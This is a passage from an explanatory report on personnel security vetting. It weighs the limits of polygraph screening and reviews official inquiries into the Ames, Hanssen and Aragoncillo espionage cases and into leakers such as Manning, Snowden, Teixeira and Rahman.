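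These benefits come from people's belief that the polygraph works. The National Research Council compares the polygraph to older rituals, such as placing a wafer on a suspect's tongue, which apparently produced confessions because people thought they worked. Researchers have also used an inert machine that people believe is a polygraph, and the Council knew of no evidence that people confess more readily when tested on a real one. When an agency reports that its polygraph programme has produced hundreds of admissions, those admissions may be the result of a frightening interview.

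Admissions have other limits. Someone who knows the research, or whose handlers have told him about it, has less reason to confess. A serious offender may also satisfy the examiner with a minor admission. For example, a spy might react to a question about foreign contacts, admit to an unreported dinner with a foreign colleague and then pass a second test. The examiner may record a success and send the spy back to work. Studies disagree on whether examiners can tell which question a person lied about.

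The idea that polygraph screening deters violations is intuitive, but the evidence for it is limited. Cumming mentions a joint study by the National Science Foundation and the White House science office, which concluded that polygraphs have value as a deterrent but that researchers needed more data on actual security compromises. The National Research Council suggested a direct test, which would compare violations among groups of staff who are retested at different intervals. Investigators would have to establish the violations without using the polygraph.

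Security officers who read polygraph results can also come to believe in the test, because they take it themselves, work in the same agencies as other employees and hear the same stories about it. Deterrence works best if employees think the test would probably expose them, but security officers need to know that it might well not.

Screening can also deter people who pose no security risk. Cumming reports that an expert panel examining security at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories in 2000 found that many staff had a "very negative" attitude to polygraphs. The panel thought scientists were especially hard to persuade because they are used to precise and reliable techniques. It still considered the polygraph essential to counterintelligence, but warned that it would not work until the people being tested accepted it.

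### How the Energy Department and the FBI responded

Congress sharply limited employers' use of polygraphs in 1988, largely because of doubts about screening, but national security agencies continued to use them. The Energy Department began polygraph screening only in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the department's laboratories. The programme started with about 800 people, but Congress then expanded it twice, and by one estimate more than 20,000 employees became subject to testing.

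The 2003 review concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham acknowledged this but decided that year to continue screening. He argued that screening deterred disclosures, that it was one part of a wider set of checks, and that a failed test would lead only to an investigation. This approach was consistent with the review's advice for agencies that used polygraph screening. Senator Jeff Bingaman replied that relying on an inaccurate technique could create false confidence.

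The department changed course in October 2006. Under its new rule, as Cumming describes it, an applicant or employee had to take a test only in one of five situations:

- a counterintelligence evaluation suggested that the person might have secret or unreported foreign ties, or be involved in certain other activities;
- the person's work involved another agency that required a test;
- another agency asked for a test before the person joined it on assignment;
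- the department selected the person for a random evaluation;
- the department was investigating a specific incident.

The number of people subject to testing fell to between 2,000 and 2,500, and the rule was still in force in February 2009. Some screening remained, because random tests are given without suspicion and other agencies' rules could still require screening tests. Random selection may preserve some deterrence at lower cost, since many people know they could be chosen. A failed test is most informative under the first and last of the five grounds, because they raise the base rate among the people tested.

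The FBI introduced its polygraph screening programme after the arrest of Robert Hanssen in 2001. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general published findings on how the FBI handled people who failed. The Washington Times (2018) reported that his office had reviewed 90 cases from 2015 and 2016, involving 78 employees and 12 job applicants. The FBI took 357 days on average to investigate an employee and decide about the clearance, and employees generally kept their access to sensitive information in the meantime. The FBI had also failed to tell the inspector general about some of the misconduct the tests uncovered, which included misuse of computer systems and unreported foreign contacts.

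Suspending everyone who fails would be unfair, because nearly all of them are loyal. A failed screening test is useful only as a reason to investigate, and an investigation that takes a year gives a spy a long time to act. He also knows that he has failed and may destroy evidence. The inspector general's findings show that an agency can pay for a screening programme and put up with its false alarms, yet lose much of the benefit by following up slowly. The findings don't show whether any of the 78 employees was a spy or whether the polygraph was right about them.

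### Looking for the source of a leak

Using the polygraph to find the source of a known leak is different from screening. The examiner can ask about one document and one newspaper story, and investigators may have a short list of people who saw the document. Suppose 50 people saw it and exactly one of them leaked it. If the test were as accurate as in the 10,000-person example, the sensitive setting would probably flag about eight innocent people, and someone who failed would have roughly a 1 in 11 chance of being the leaker. With the strict setting, someone who failed would have about a 1 in 2 chance of being the leaker, but the leaker would have a 4 in 5 chance of passing.

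These odds are much better than in screening, but not good enough to justify dismissing anyone. They also depend on the list being complete. If the leaker got the document from a colleague and is not among the 50, everyone who fails is innocent. A concealed information test about the document's contents would be useless, because everyone on the list has read it. A test about something only the leaker would know, such as where he met the journalist, might work if investigators knew the answer.

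The agency loses this advantage if it widens the search. If it tests several thousand employees and asks whether they have ever spoken to a journalist without permission, it is screening again. It might find many people who have broken a rule without finding the person responsible for the leak that started the inquiry.

### Alternatives and better experiments

In 2003 the main alternatives to conventional polygraph testing were computer scoring of polygraph charts, analysis of voices and facial expressions, and measurements of brain activity. The National Research Council found that none had outperformed the polygraph or was likely to replace it for screening in the near future. It saw the most potential in measuring brain activity, though research on it had barely begun. Computer programs could in theory use more of the information in a chart than a human scorer does, but nobody had shown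 that they were more accurate.

A new machine would not solve the problem of vague questions. If the engineer does not know whether mentioning a project to her husband counts as disclosure, her answer will be as hard to interpret with a brain scan as with a blood pressure cuff. New methods also need fair comparison with old ones, and the joint study by the National Science Foundation and the White House science office called for standard ways to do this, according to Cumming.

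Better studies of polygraph screening are possible. The National Research Council suggested training actors to lie or tell the truth and presenting them to examiners as applicants for sensitive posts. Examiners would face something close to a real screening case, and the researchers would know who was lying. Another option was to collect the charts of confessed spies whom investigators had caught by other means and mix them with the charts of randomly chosen people from the same programmes. Scorers who did not know which charts were which would try to pick out the spies. There would be few spies' charts, but they would come from people who really had something to hide.

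## The inquiries into Ames and Hanssen

Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI did more damage than any other known spies in their agencies' histories. After their arrests, investigators reviewed their files and interviewed both men and hundreds of other people. The main public accounts of the Ames case are the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) and the abstract of a longer report by the CIA Inspector General. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) covers Hanssen.

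Ames joined the CIA in 1962. By 1983 he led the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations, where he could learn about nearly all of the agency's Soviet sources. In April 1985, worried about debts from his divorce, he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered information for $50,000. Two months later he gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten of the best American sources. He kept spying until the FBI arrested him in February 1994.

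Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and worked mostly on Soviet counterintelligence. He spied from 1979 to 1981, from 1985 to 1991 and from 1999 until his arrest in February 2001. The Soviets executed at least three of the people he betrayed.

| Check | Ames | Hanssen |
|---|---|---|
| Entry investigation | Passed in 1962, including a polygraph test | Passed, without a polygraph test |
| Reinvestigation | 1983, before he spied, found no serious problem; 1991, while he was spying, found unexplained wealth | One in 20 years, in 1996, between two periods of spying; warning signs left unresolved |
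| Polygraph while employed | Passed in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying | Never tested |
| Finances | Inquiry began in 1989, stalled, and exposed him in 1992 | No detailed financial disclosure |
| Colleagues' reports | Many people noticed his drinking and spending; one reported his wealth in 1989 | His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported suspicious cash in 1990; a supervisor dismissed it |
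| Computer audit | Copied secret files to disks without being stopped | The system could record his searches, but nobody reviewed them |

The CIA carried out most of these checks on Ames, so his case is evidence about how they work. Hanssen's case provides little evidence of how a full programme would have performed, because the FBI left out most of the checks.

### Ames's polygraph tests

At his entry test in March 1962, Ames admitted that he and a friend had "borrowed" a liquor shop's delivery bicycle while drunk. He passed, and a background investigation completed that May found nothing adverse in police records, although police in Washington had arrested him for intoxication in April. Investigators may have checked the records before the arrest. He was 20 and did not start spying for another 23 years, so it is hard to blame the entry checks for it.

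Ames had been spying for a year when he took a routine polygraph test in May 1986, his first in ten years. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, he reacted consistently when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had "pitched" him, meaning asked him to work for it. Ames explained that his job involved pitching Soviets, that a defector might have told them about him, and that he was worried about being pitched in Rome, his next post. The examiner accepted this explanation, repeated the questions and passed him, and the examiner's supervisors agreed.

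FBI examiners looked at the same charts in June 1993. They concluded that the CIA had never resolved the reaction to the "pitch" question, and they saw significant signs of deception about unauthorized disclosure. But the FBI had begun investigating Ames that spring, so its examiners probably knew he was a suspect. They might have found similar signs in the charts of loyal officers if they had expected deception.

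Ames took his 1991 polygraph test on 12 April, the day the Office of Security received the results of his reinvestigation. The examiners didn't see those results, and nobody was required to show them. They knew vaguely that there was a question about his wealth, but neither the examiner nor the supervisor remembered seeing a memo that set out the details. Counterintelligence staff had wanted the test to look routine so that Ames would not realise they suspected him.

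When the examiner asked Ames whether he was concealing any financial difficulties, he said no and showed no reaction. He may well have been telling the truth, because the KGB had paid him more than $1.8 million by then. He also showed no reaction when asked whether he worked for a foreign intelligence service, but he kept reacting for several hours to a question about concealing contacts with foreigners. The examiner stopped and called the test incomplete. Four days later a different examiner repeated it, found no sign of deception and passed him. The first examiner wrote in the file that Ames did not seem to be a spy, but admitted to being "not 100% convinced because of the money situation."

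In both years, Ames reacted to a relevant question in his first session and passed after further discussion or testing. A stricter agency could have flagged him twice. But CIA operations officers meet foreigners as part of their job, and many loyal ones may react to questions about foreign contacts. We can't judge whether the examiners were careless without knowing how often such officers reacted in the same way and how many of them the CIA passed on a second attempt, and neither public account of the case gives those numbers.

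Several current and former examiners told the CIA's investigators that Ames's polygraph charts were invalid because his examiners had been too friendly. They argued that Ames would not necessarily have shown the expected reactions if he did not fear detection. They may be right, but this is a convenient explanation after a failure. If friendliness can invalidate a test, the CIA also could not rely on passes from other sessions that were equally friendly.

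Ames said that the KGB never trained him to beat the test and only told him to relax. He thought of it as "rolling the dice", and passing in 1986 gave him confidence. After he passed again in 1991, the team looking for the spy became less suspicious of him, and its members took the test and the reinvestigation together as "a clean bill of health". Because the test was so weak, his pass should have counted for very little against the fact that he had bought a large house with cash.

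### What happened to the reports of his wealth

Ames made little effort to hide his money while he was in Rome from 1986 to 1989. One officer called his spending "blatantly excessive" and said everyone talked about it. The security officer in Rome raised it with the senior CIA officer there, but Ames had encouraged colleagues to believe that his Colombian wife, Rosario, came from a rich family. Nobody noted his spending in his personnel or security file.

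The CIA had already missed a chance to test this story when it investigated Rosario before the couple married. She passed a CIA polygraph test, and some of her friends said that she came from a wealthy family, but the CIA made no financial checks in Colombia.

In November 1989 a colleague told the CIA's Counterintelligence Center that Ames was living beyond his means. The tip was very good because the colleague knew that his wife's family was not wealthy and that Ames had had access to the lost Soviet cases. The investigator soon found that Ames had bought a house for $540,000 with no record of a mortgage. In January 1990 the Treasury reported three large cash transactions by Ames, totaling about $50,000.

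The inquiry then stalled because the investigator left for a two-month training course and nobody took over his work. When he returned, his superiors gave him other leads. In December 1990 he asked for a reinvestigation and a polygraph test. The Office of Security checked Ames's credit union account and found a $25,000 loan for his Jaguar, which made the car look less suspicious. The office's officials later said they hadn't known the law allowed them to ask other financial institutions for records.

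Ames's reinvestigation was thorough. Colleagues said that he left his safe open, drank at lunch, had an unusual number of contacts with Soviet and East European officials and had paid cash for his house. One said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then withdrew the remark because Ames did not fit the profile. The security officer who assessed these findings decided they had no implications for counterintelligence, and the investigator thought he had learned nothing new from them.

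In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá finally looked into Rosario's family. Relying on very limited information, he reported that they were well connected and had donated land worth several million dollars for a sports ground. His report seemed to confirm Ames's story, and the CIA paused the inquiry that autumn.

Investigators returned to Ames's finances in the spring of 1992, and by August they could match many of his deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. By October, nearly three years after the colleague's tip, this evidence had made them fairly certain that he was the spy. He was arrested 16 months later. The FBI later calculated that he had spent at least $1.4 million since April 1985, about four times his take-home pay.

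The CIA Inspector General judged that the main failing was that people inside the agency did not share damaging information about Ames or coordinate their work. This seems fair, because the vetting produced evidence that should have led to a search of his bank records, which is about as much as anyone can ask of a reinvestigation, but adjudicators and investigators did not act on it. A more sensitive polygraph might have helped, but so would having someone cover for the investigator during those two months.

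### What the FBI never asked Hanssen

Hanssen looked like a good recruit. He had a business degree, had qualified as an accountant and had served in the Chicago police. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the FBI's entry investigation found no sign that he was likely to spy and did not uncover his low self-esteem or his fascination with espionage. The inspector general thought these traits probably mattered more in his first decision to spy than anything that happened to him in the FBI. That judgement is difficult to test because many people who apply to work in counterintelligence presumably find spying interesting, and few questionnaires ask about low self-esteem.

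Hanssen's only reinvestigation came in 1996. The investigators did not interview him and could not see his personnel file, security file or credit report. They spoke mainly to references he had supplied. In the older survey of American investigations, such references had produced little adverse information. The investigators still found questions about his finances and his contacts with a Russian defector, but nobody resolved them. He was between two periods of spying at the time, and the KGB had last paid him in December 1991, so a good investigation would have had to find traces of money and misconduct from earlier years.

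Hanssen left many traces of his spying. The KGB had given him at least $500,000 in cash, some of which he paid into a savings account in his own name at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. He also told stories about family wealth and successful investments. In 1990 his brother-in-law, FBI agent Mark Wauck, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. Wauck reported this and other suspicions to a supervisor, who took no action. The two men later remembered the conversation very differently, but the inspector general believed Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up, and noted that the FBI had no procedure requiring the supervisor to pass on the report.

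Colleagues also saw Hanssen mishandle secrets repeatedly. He gave sensitive information to a Soviet defector, broke into colleagues' computer files and tried to install password-cracking software. After the break-in he told managers that he had been demonstrating a security flaw, and they believed him. None of his security breaches appeared in his personnel or security file, so anyone considering him for his next job would have seen a misleadingly clean record. The inspector general thought these breaches made him unfit to handle sensitive information, but did not claim they proved he was a spy. An adjudicator could have found him unfit without predicting espionage.

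A computer audit could have given much more specific evidence. Hanssen made thousands of searches in the FBI's case system, including for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. An agent might look up his own name out of curiosity, but searches for those places would be hard to explain. The system could produce a record of such searches, but the FBI checked it only when someone alleged wrongdoing.

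After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's National Security Division asked for random polygraph tests. The bureau's leaders refused, largely because they worried about false positives. Their worry was reasonable, since nearly everyone who failed would have been loyal. We can't know whether Hanssen would have failed one. But the leaders also did not use other available checks, such as reviewing computer searches, that would have put fewer loyal people under suspicion.

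### What the spies said would have stopped them

Hanssen told investigators that if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, "I would never have done it." He named meaningful financial disclosure as the security measure that would have deterred him most. Ames said he might not have decided to spy in April 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph test the following year.

These statements are some of the only direct evidence on deterrence, but they are weak evidence. Both men spoke after their arrest, and they may have found it more comfortable to blame lax security than themselves. Each also named a check that he was not expecting when he began spying. Ames went on spying after his 1986 test and did not stop when another was due.

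Hanssen's behaviour is more persuasive evidence of deterrence. In December 1991 he broke off contact with the KGB. He said he felt guilty and had confessed to priests, but the inspector general was sceptical because Hanssen stopped just as the Soviet Union was collapsing and the FBI and CIA were starting a new search for spies, which he knew about. If the higher risk of exposure made him stop, it deterred him only temporarily. He made a reckless approach to Russian military intelligence in 1993, and by 1999 he was in debt and spying again.

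Hanssen and Ames could have lied on a financial disclosure form, and both had cover stories ready. Ames had a notarised letter describing his house as a gift from his mother-in-law. Disclosure forms are therefore much more useful when someone compares them with bank records. Such a comparison might have exposed both men, since neither had a legitimate source for so much cash.

### Polygraph results in three other cases

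Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She passed a polygraph in 1994 and kept spying until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. A colleague had reported suspicions about her in 1996, but the security official who interviewed her did not find enough to pursue. He thought of her again four years later, when he heard that the FBI was looking for a Cuban agent. She spied out of conviction and took little money, so the financial disclosure that the Hanssen inquiry recommended would probably have revealed nothing.

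The best American evidence for routine polygraph tests is the case of Harold Nicholson, the CIA officer whose routine testing in 1995 led to his arrest. The results suggested that he was hiding contact with a foreign intelligence service. Ames had also reacted to a question about foreign contacts, but the CIA had accepted his second test. Nicholson took his tests after the Ames scandal, when examiners and investigators had strong reasons to take an unresolved result seriously.

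The CIA hired Edward Lee Howard in 1981 and told him about its operations in Moscow while preparing him for a post there. In 1983 he made damaging admissions during a polygraph examination and the agency dismissed him, but by then he had already learned the secrets. He grew bitter over the following year and is believed to have sold them to the KGB in 1985. His case suggests that agencies should finish testing people before briefing them, and should think carefully about how they dismiss someone who knows a great deal.

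We can't estimate from these cases how often the polygraph catches spies, because they leave out any spies who passed and were never detected. They show that a test can miss a committed spy and can also lead to a successful investigation. A test's usefulness depends a good deal on what the agency does with the result.

### The officer who was not a spy

Investigators knew by the mid-1990s that Ames's espionage could not account for all of the American losses, and the FBI searched for another spy. It assumed early on that the spy worked for the CIA. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI had understandable reasons for initially choosing a particular CIA officer as its lead suspect. But the FBI became more convinced of his guilt even though a long investigation produced no conclusive evidence against him.

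Some of the officer's behaviour was ambiguous or seemed suspicious. The investigators also believed that an objective, scientific process had led them to him, which made them slow to question the result. They sent the Justice Department a 70-page report describing him as an important KGB spy and asked whether it could prosecute him. Several senior FBI managers had serious doubts, but the report did not reflect them. In late 2000, while prosecutors were still considering the case, the FBI received information identifying Hanssen. It later exonerated the CIA officer.

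The officer was Brian Kelley, whom the CIA kept on leave for well over a year. The mistake also protected Hanssen, because the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during the search. In the spring of 1999 Hanssen found the investigation in the FBI's computer system and learned the suspect's name within a day. He told investigators that he wanted to "save" the man by warning the KGB. His account may be self-serving, and he also had money troubles, but the inspector general accepted the discovery as one of two reasons he resumed spying.

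The false alarm in this case disrupted an innocent person's life and took up years of investigators' time, and Hanssen gave away more secrets while they were looking at someone else. The earlier calculation of whether a check is worthwhile used the same amount of harm for every false alarm. In a search for a known leak, a false alarm can do far more harm if investigators become attached to the wrong suspect.

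### How many loyal staff showed the same signs?

Ames drank too much, broke security rules, did poor work and drove a Jaguar. His colleagues saw these things one at a time, alongside the faults of many people who were not spies, so the signs were harder to recognize then than they seem after his arrest. An inquiry that starts with a spy and works backwards will find warning signs in almost any career. As with the files of other known spies, we need to know how many loyal officers had the same signs before we can judge how well those signs predict espionage.

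The inquiries did not systematically count the officers who had similar problems and never spied, but several managers told the CIA inspector general that heavy drinking was common among operations staff in the 1980s and that other officers had much worse problems. The inspector general concluded that alcohol abuse had not been shown to predict espionage, because spies are so rare compared with heavy drinkers. But he also argued that the combination of Ames's access, new wealth, laziness and poor performance should have made him stand out. That combination is certainly more unusual than any one part of it. The access and the money probably distinguished him most, since weak performers were common.

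The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes a related search in which an investigator reviewed 90 employees of one CIA office and came up with ten suspects. He reported that "there are so many problem personalities...that no one stands out." At that point, investigators could not connect any of the ten to the lost cases.

In 1991 the joint CIA and FBI team listed 198 CIA employees who had had access to the lost cases and picked out 29, including Ames, for priority attention. Members admitted that the selection was more art than science and that CIA members relied partly on "vibes". If the other 28 were all loyal, the team flagged 28 of 197 loyal people, a false positive rate of 14 per cent. The shortlist was quite useful because investigators had good reason to think there was a spy in the group. At the same rate, a security office screening 10,000 ordinary employees would flag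 about 1,400 loyal ones.

Unexplained wealth seems to have been a better clue. In 1988, a year before the tip about Ames, the CIA received a similar tip about another officer in the same division. This officer had access to some of the lost cases, had trouble with polygraph tests and was spending far more than his or her salary. After a year-long investigation, the officer showed that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. The CIA still removed the officer from sensitive operations.

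Colleagues reported two officers in the division for unexplained spending. One was a spy, and the other had married into money. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and colleagues may have said nothing about other wealthy officers. But a sign that is right even one time in ten would be very good by the standards of vetting. The earlier false alarm also helps explain the slow response to Ames. The same investigator handled both cases, and he had just spent a year finding out that the other officer's wealth had an innocent explanation when Ames offered almost the same one.

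Hanssen's case shows the risk of basing a list of warning signs on a previous spy, since someone looking for another Ames would have had little reason to look at him. He had six children, went to Mass every day and spoke strongly against communism. He did not drink heavily, gamble or, as far as colleagues could see, spend lavishly.

Some of the inquiries' criticisms depend more on hindsight than others. It is unfair to say that managers should have recognised a spy from his drinking, but much fairer to say that the CIA should have checked where Ames got half a million dollars, because that check made sense whatever the source turned out to be. The same is true of recording security breaches and passing on the report from Hanssen's worried brother-in-law. These steps need few resources, and an agency can justify them without claiming that it could have known the employee was a spy.

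### The FBI four years later

The 2003 inquiry made 21 recommendations to the FBI. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) found improvements and several gaps. The number of people subject to periodic and random polygraph tests had risen from 550 in 2001 to 18,384 in 2005, but the FBI carried out only 4,721 personnel security tests in fiscal years 2002 to 2005. The FBI had set up a unit to investigate possible spies in its ranks, but gave that unit two other programmes to run.

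Reinvestigations were still weak. FBI security officers now interviewed employees, which nobody had done with Hanssen, but they prepared using only the employee's own questionnaire. The FBI had also stopped interviewing neighbours and references in most cases. In 2005 it abandoned a poorly planned and managed project to replace the case system that Hanssen had searched. The old system was more secure than before, but authorised users could still search for cases unrelated to their work.

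The case of Leandro Aragoncillo delayed the review and let the inspector general test the reforms. Aragoncillo, a former White House employee born in the Philippines, applied in 2003 to become an FBI intelligence analyst. His credit report showed large debts and a substantial recent payment to a creditor. The FBI did not ask about either, and someone noted in his file that the report contained "no pertinent information". In a polygraph test in April 2004, he denied ever disclosing classified information to an unauthorised person, and the examiner found no sign of deception. Aragoncillo later admitted that he had passed secrets while working at the White House.

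The FBI gave him a Top Secret clearance that June. Officials noted that he was not eligible for some especially sensitive intelligence because two of his siblings were not American citizens. He received access to it anyway, apparently because the specialist who approved the access did not check his questionnaire answers.

Several of Aragoncillo's co-workers noticed that he kept leaving the office to take calls on his mobile phone. They told his supervisor, who did not think this was unusual. The supervisor may have been right to give the calls little weight, since plenty of loyal people take private calls from relatives. On 5 November 2004 an analyst saw that Aragoncillo had searched the case system for "Philippines" and "corruption", although his group worked on terrorism. She reported it the same day and mentioned that people had become more careful since Hanssen.

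The security officer doubted there was a problem, because Aragoncillo's screen faced the room and a spy would surely be more discreet. The officer did not check the record of Aragoncillo's searches. In March 2005 a separate concern arose about Aragoncillo's involvement in an associate's immigration case, and FBI headquarters treated it as ordinary misconduct. Nobody audited his searches until July, eight months after the analyst's report. The audit quickly led to an espionage investigation, and he was under arrest by September. According to the criminal complaint, he had downloaded and printed 101 sensitive documents about the Philippines in three and a half months, 37 of them classified Secret. He received a ten-year prison sentence in 2007.

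Aragoncillo's case is a better test of a full programme than Hanssen's, because the FBI had by then added many of the checks it lacked in the 1990s. The FBI still hired him, already a spy, after a polygraph and a background investigation. A colleague later noticed and reported something specific, and computer records confirmed it once someone looked. The inspector general could not say whether more careful vetting would have kept him out, since nobody knows what questions about his debts would have uncovered.

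Computer records have another advantage over signs such as drinking or debt, which is that an agency has the same records for its loyal staff. It can count how many loyal employees search for their own names or for cases outside their work, and so estimate how many false alarms an audit rule would cause before using it to investigate anyone.

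## Vetted people who disclosed secrets to the public

Ames and Hanssen sold secrets to a foreign service, which had good reason to conceal the sales. People who disclose secrets to the public usually aren't paid, and what they took may soon be widely known. American vetting focuses on foreign ties, money trouble and anything that could expose a person to blackmail. Someone who leaks out of conviction, resentment or a wish to impress friends may have had none of these problems when investigators checked.

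### Why so few leaks reach a court

PERSEREC's database of 209 Americans includes only seven people prosecuted for leaks, which Herbig defines as disclosures of classified information to the public, usually through the press. That count is a poor measure of how common leaks are. Between 2005 and 2009, agencies referred 153 cases to the Justice Department, which opened 26 investigations, identified 14 suspects and indicted nobody. The Obama administration then prosecuted about a dozen people, more than all previous administrations since 1945 combined. Prosecutors had become more eager to bring cases, and phone and email records had made sources easier to trace.

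The database's rules also lower the number. They exclude Edward Snowden, who has not stood trial, and Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the press a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971 and was never convicted. They count Samuel Morison as a spy because he sent classified photographs to a British magazine.

Many leaks never lead to a referral. Officials disclose secrets to test a policy, to undermine a rival's policy or to look important, and an agency is unlikely to report a leak that its own leaders wanted. Even a determined search can fail to find the source. After the Associated Press learned of a foiled bomb plot in 2012, the FBI interviewed 550 people over a year without success, and it identified Donald Sachtleben, a retired FBI bomb technician working as a contractor, only after obtaining reporters' phone records. Prosecuted leakers are therefore a selected group, and their motives may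 not be typical of leakers in general.

The 153 referrals, about 31 a year, do allow a rough estimate. If each involved a different person and about 4.2 million people held clearances, about 1 in 4,600 clearance holders would leak something serious enough for a referral during a 30-year career. That is more than 20 times the rate for known espionage. One person may account for several referrals, but agencies also miss or ignore many leaks, so the true rate is probably higher.

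### What moved the seven

Herbig found three motives that recurred among the seven, and money was not one of them.

| | Gave secrets to | Objected to a policy | Enjoyed being the expert | Wanted to help someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Franklin | Two pro-Israel lobbyists | Yes | Yes | |
| Matthew Diaz | A civil rights lawyer | Yes | | Yes |
| Shamai Leibowitz | A blogger | Yes | Yes | |
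| Chelsea Manning | WikiLeaks | Yes | | Yes |
| Stephen Kim | A Fox News reporter | | Yes | Yes |
| John Kiriakou | Reporters | Yes | Yes | |
| Donald Sachtleben | An Associated Press reporter | | Yes | |

Kim was a respected analyst of North Korea's nuclear programme who usually avoided the press and had complained to colleagues about leaks. A reporter cultivated him for months and told him he was brilliant. Kim later told the FBI that the reporter had "exploited my vanity." Kim's colleagues would probably have told a background investigator that he was careful with secrets.

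Diaz joined the Navy as a lawyer in 1995. In 2004 the Navy sent him to the prison at Guantanamo Bay, just after the Supreme Court had ruled that the detainees could challenge their detention in federal court. The government would not tell defence lawyers whom it was holding. Diaz thought this was illegal, so he printed the names of 551 detainees and posted them to a lawyer inside a valentine card. Investigators could not have asked him about this dispute in 1995 because it did not yet exist.

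Leibowitz is a better candidate for early detection. He blogged about political activism, and he leaked transcripts of FBI wiretaps about three months after starting work as a linguist for the bureau. But rejecting everyone who blogs about politics would exclude far more people who would keep secrets than leakers.

### Chelsea Manning

Chelsea Manning, then a 22-year-old Army private known as Bradley, arrived in Iraq as an intelligence analyst in late 2009. She had a Top Secret clearance with access to especially sensitive intelligence. Her job did not normally require a polygraph, and her first investigation was too recent for her to be due for another. Background files are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the investigator missed anything important. But her objections to the war grew partly out of what she saw in Iraq, after the Army had cleared her.

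Her superiors saw many warning signs. An instructor at the Army's intelligence school later testified that he had disciplined her for mentioning classified work in videos she posted online. Herbig writes that officers had doubts about sending her to Iraq but badly needed analysts. In December 2009 she overturned a table during a counselling session, and another soldier had to restrain her. Her supervisor, Master Sergeant Paul Adkins, described her instability in memos. In April 2010 she emailed him about her distress over her gender, but he did not tell his commanders until after her arrest.

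From February 2010 Manning copied files onto CDs disguised as music and sent them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. She took more than 700,000 documents, including war logs and diplomatic cables. The Army removed her from the secure room only in May, after she hit another soldier. A hacker she had confided in online turned her in; the Army's security checks had not exposed her. A court martial sentenced her to 35 years, but President Obama commuted most of it and she left prison in 2017.

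### Edward Snowden

Snowden had far more vetting than Manning. He worked for the CIA and then for contractors at the NSA, and in his memoir he describes passing a polygraph before he received his clearance. A private firm, USIS, carried out his reinvestigation in 2011. Two years later, a federal inspector general told senators that the reinvestigation might not have been thorough. The Justice Department accused USIS of passing off at least 665,000 unfinished investigations as complete between 2008 and 2012, though it did not claim that Snowden's was one of them.

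A better investigation of Snowden might have found some conflict at work. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee described him as a disgruntled employee who often clashed with managers and had exaggerated his qualifications. It said he began copying documents in bulk two weeks after a reprimand in summer 2012. His supporters dispute much of this account. Herbig dates the start of his copying to about April 2012, and if she is right, the reprimand did not cause it.

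Other signs were visible but gave colleagues no good reason to report Snowden. One colleague told *Forbes* that he wore a hooded top with a parody of the NSA's logo and kept a copy of the Constitution on his desk.

Snowden was a systems administrator, so he had unusually wide access. He used automated software to gather documents and logged in with some of his co-workers' credentials. The NSA later suspended the clearances of three employees who had let him use their credentials. He denies tricking anyone. Nobody stopped him before he flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 and gave journalists the files. He chose to reveal his name to the public in June.

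### Jack Teixeira

Teixeira was a computer technician in an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He received a Top Secret clearance in 2021, and by 2022 he was posting secrets in a private group on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. His job did not normally require a polygraph test, and his background investigation was only about a year old.

Prosecutors told the court that Jack Teixeira's high school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about weapons and make racial threats, and that the police had then refused him a firearms licence. The Air Force inspector general found that nobody had passed the results of his clearance investigation to his unit, which might have reacted sooner to his later behaviour if it had known about them.

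Teixeira's unit noticed several warning signs. According to memos that prosecutors filed in court, a sergeant saw in September 2022 that he had taken notes on intelligence reports and put a note in his pocket. Superiors told him to stop taking notes. The next month he asked suspiciously specific questions at a briefing, and they told him to stop looking into intelligence he did not need. In January 2023 another sergeant caught him reading such intelligence again, but he kept his access.

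The inspector general concluded that members of the unit had failed to act properly on the airman's "intelligence-seeking activities" (Stars and Stripes, 2023), but found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was disclosing what he read. A few colleagues knew more than they reported, and feared that security officers would overreact. If any of them had come forward, the leaks would probably have ended months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people and removed the wing's commander, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*.

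Teixeira was caught because his online friends shared the documents outside their closed group. The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation* describes how the documents spread to Twitter and beyond. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. Prosecutors said he wanted to impress his friends, while his lawyers said he wanted to educate them about world events. In November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

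### Two leakers from the CIA

Asif Rahman joined the CIA in 2016 and presumably passed a polygraph then, since the agency polygraphs its applicants. By 2024 he had worked there long enough to be due for a reinvestigation or to be enrolled in continuous vetting. The Justice Department's *Former CIA Analyst Sentenced to Over Three Years in Prison* mentions neither a polygraph nor any later vetting, so his case can't show whether either failed.

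On 17 October 2024 he printed two Top Secret documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, photographed them and sent them to people who weren't authorized to see them. The documents were on social media by the next day. A grand jury indicted him three weeks later, and the FBI arrested him as he arrived for work in Cambodia. But according to The Spokesman-Review, he had been leaking since the spring, when he took home five secret documents. The agency either did not notice the earlier leaks or could not trace them in time to prevent the later ones.

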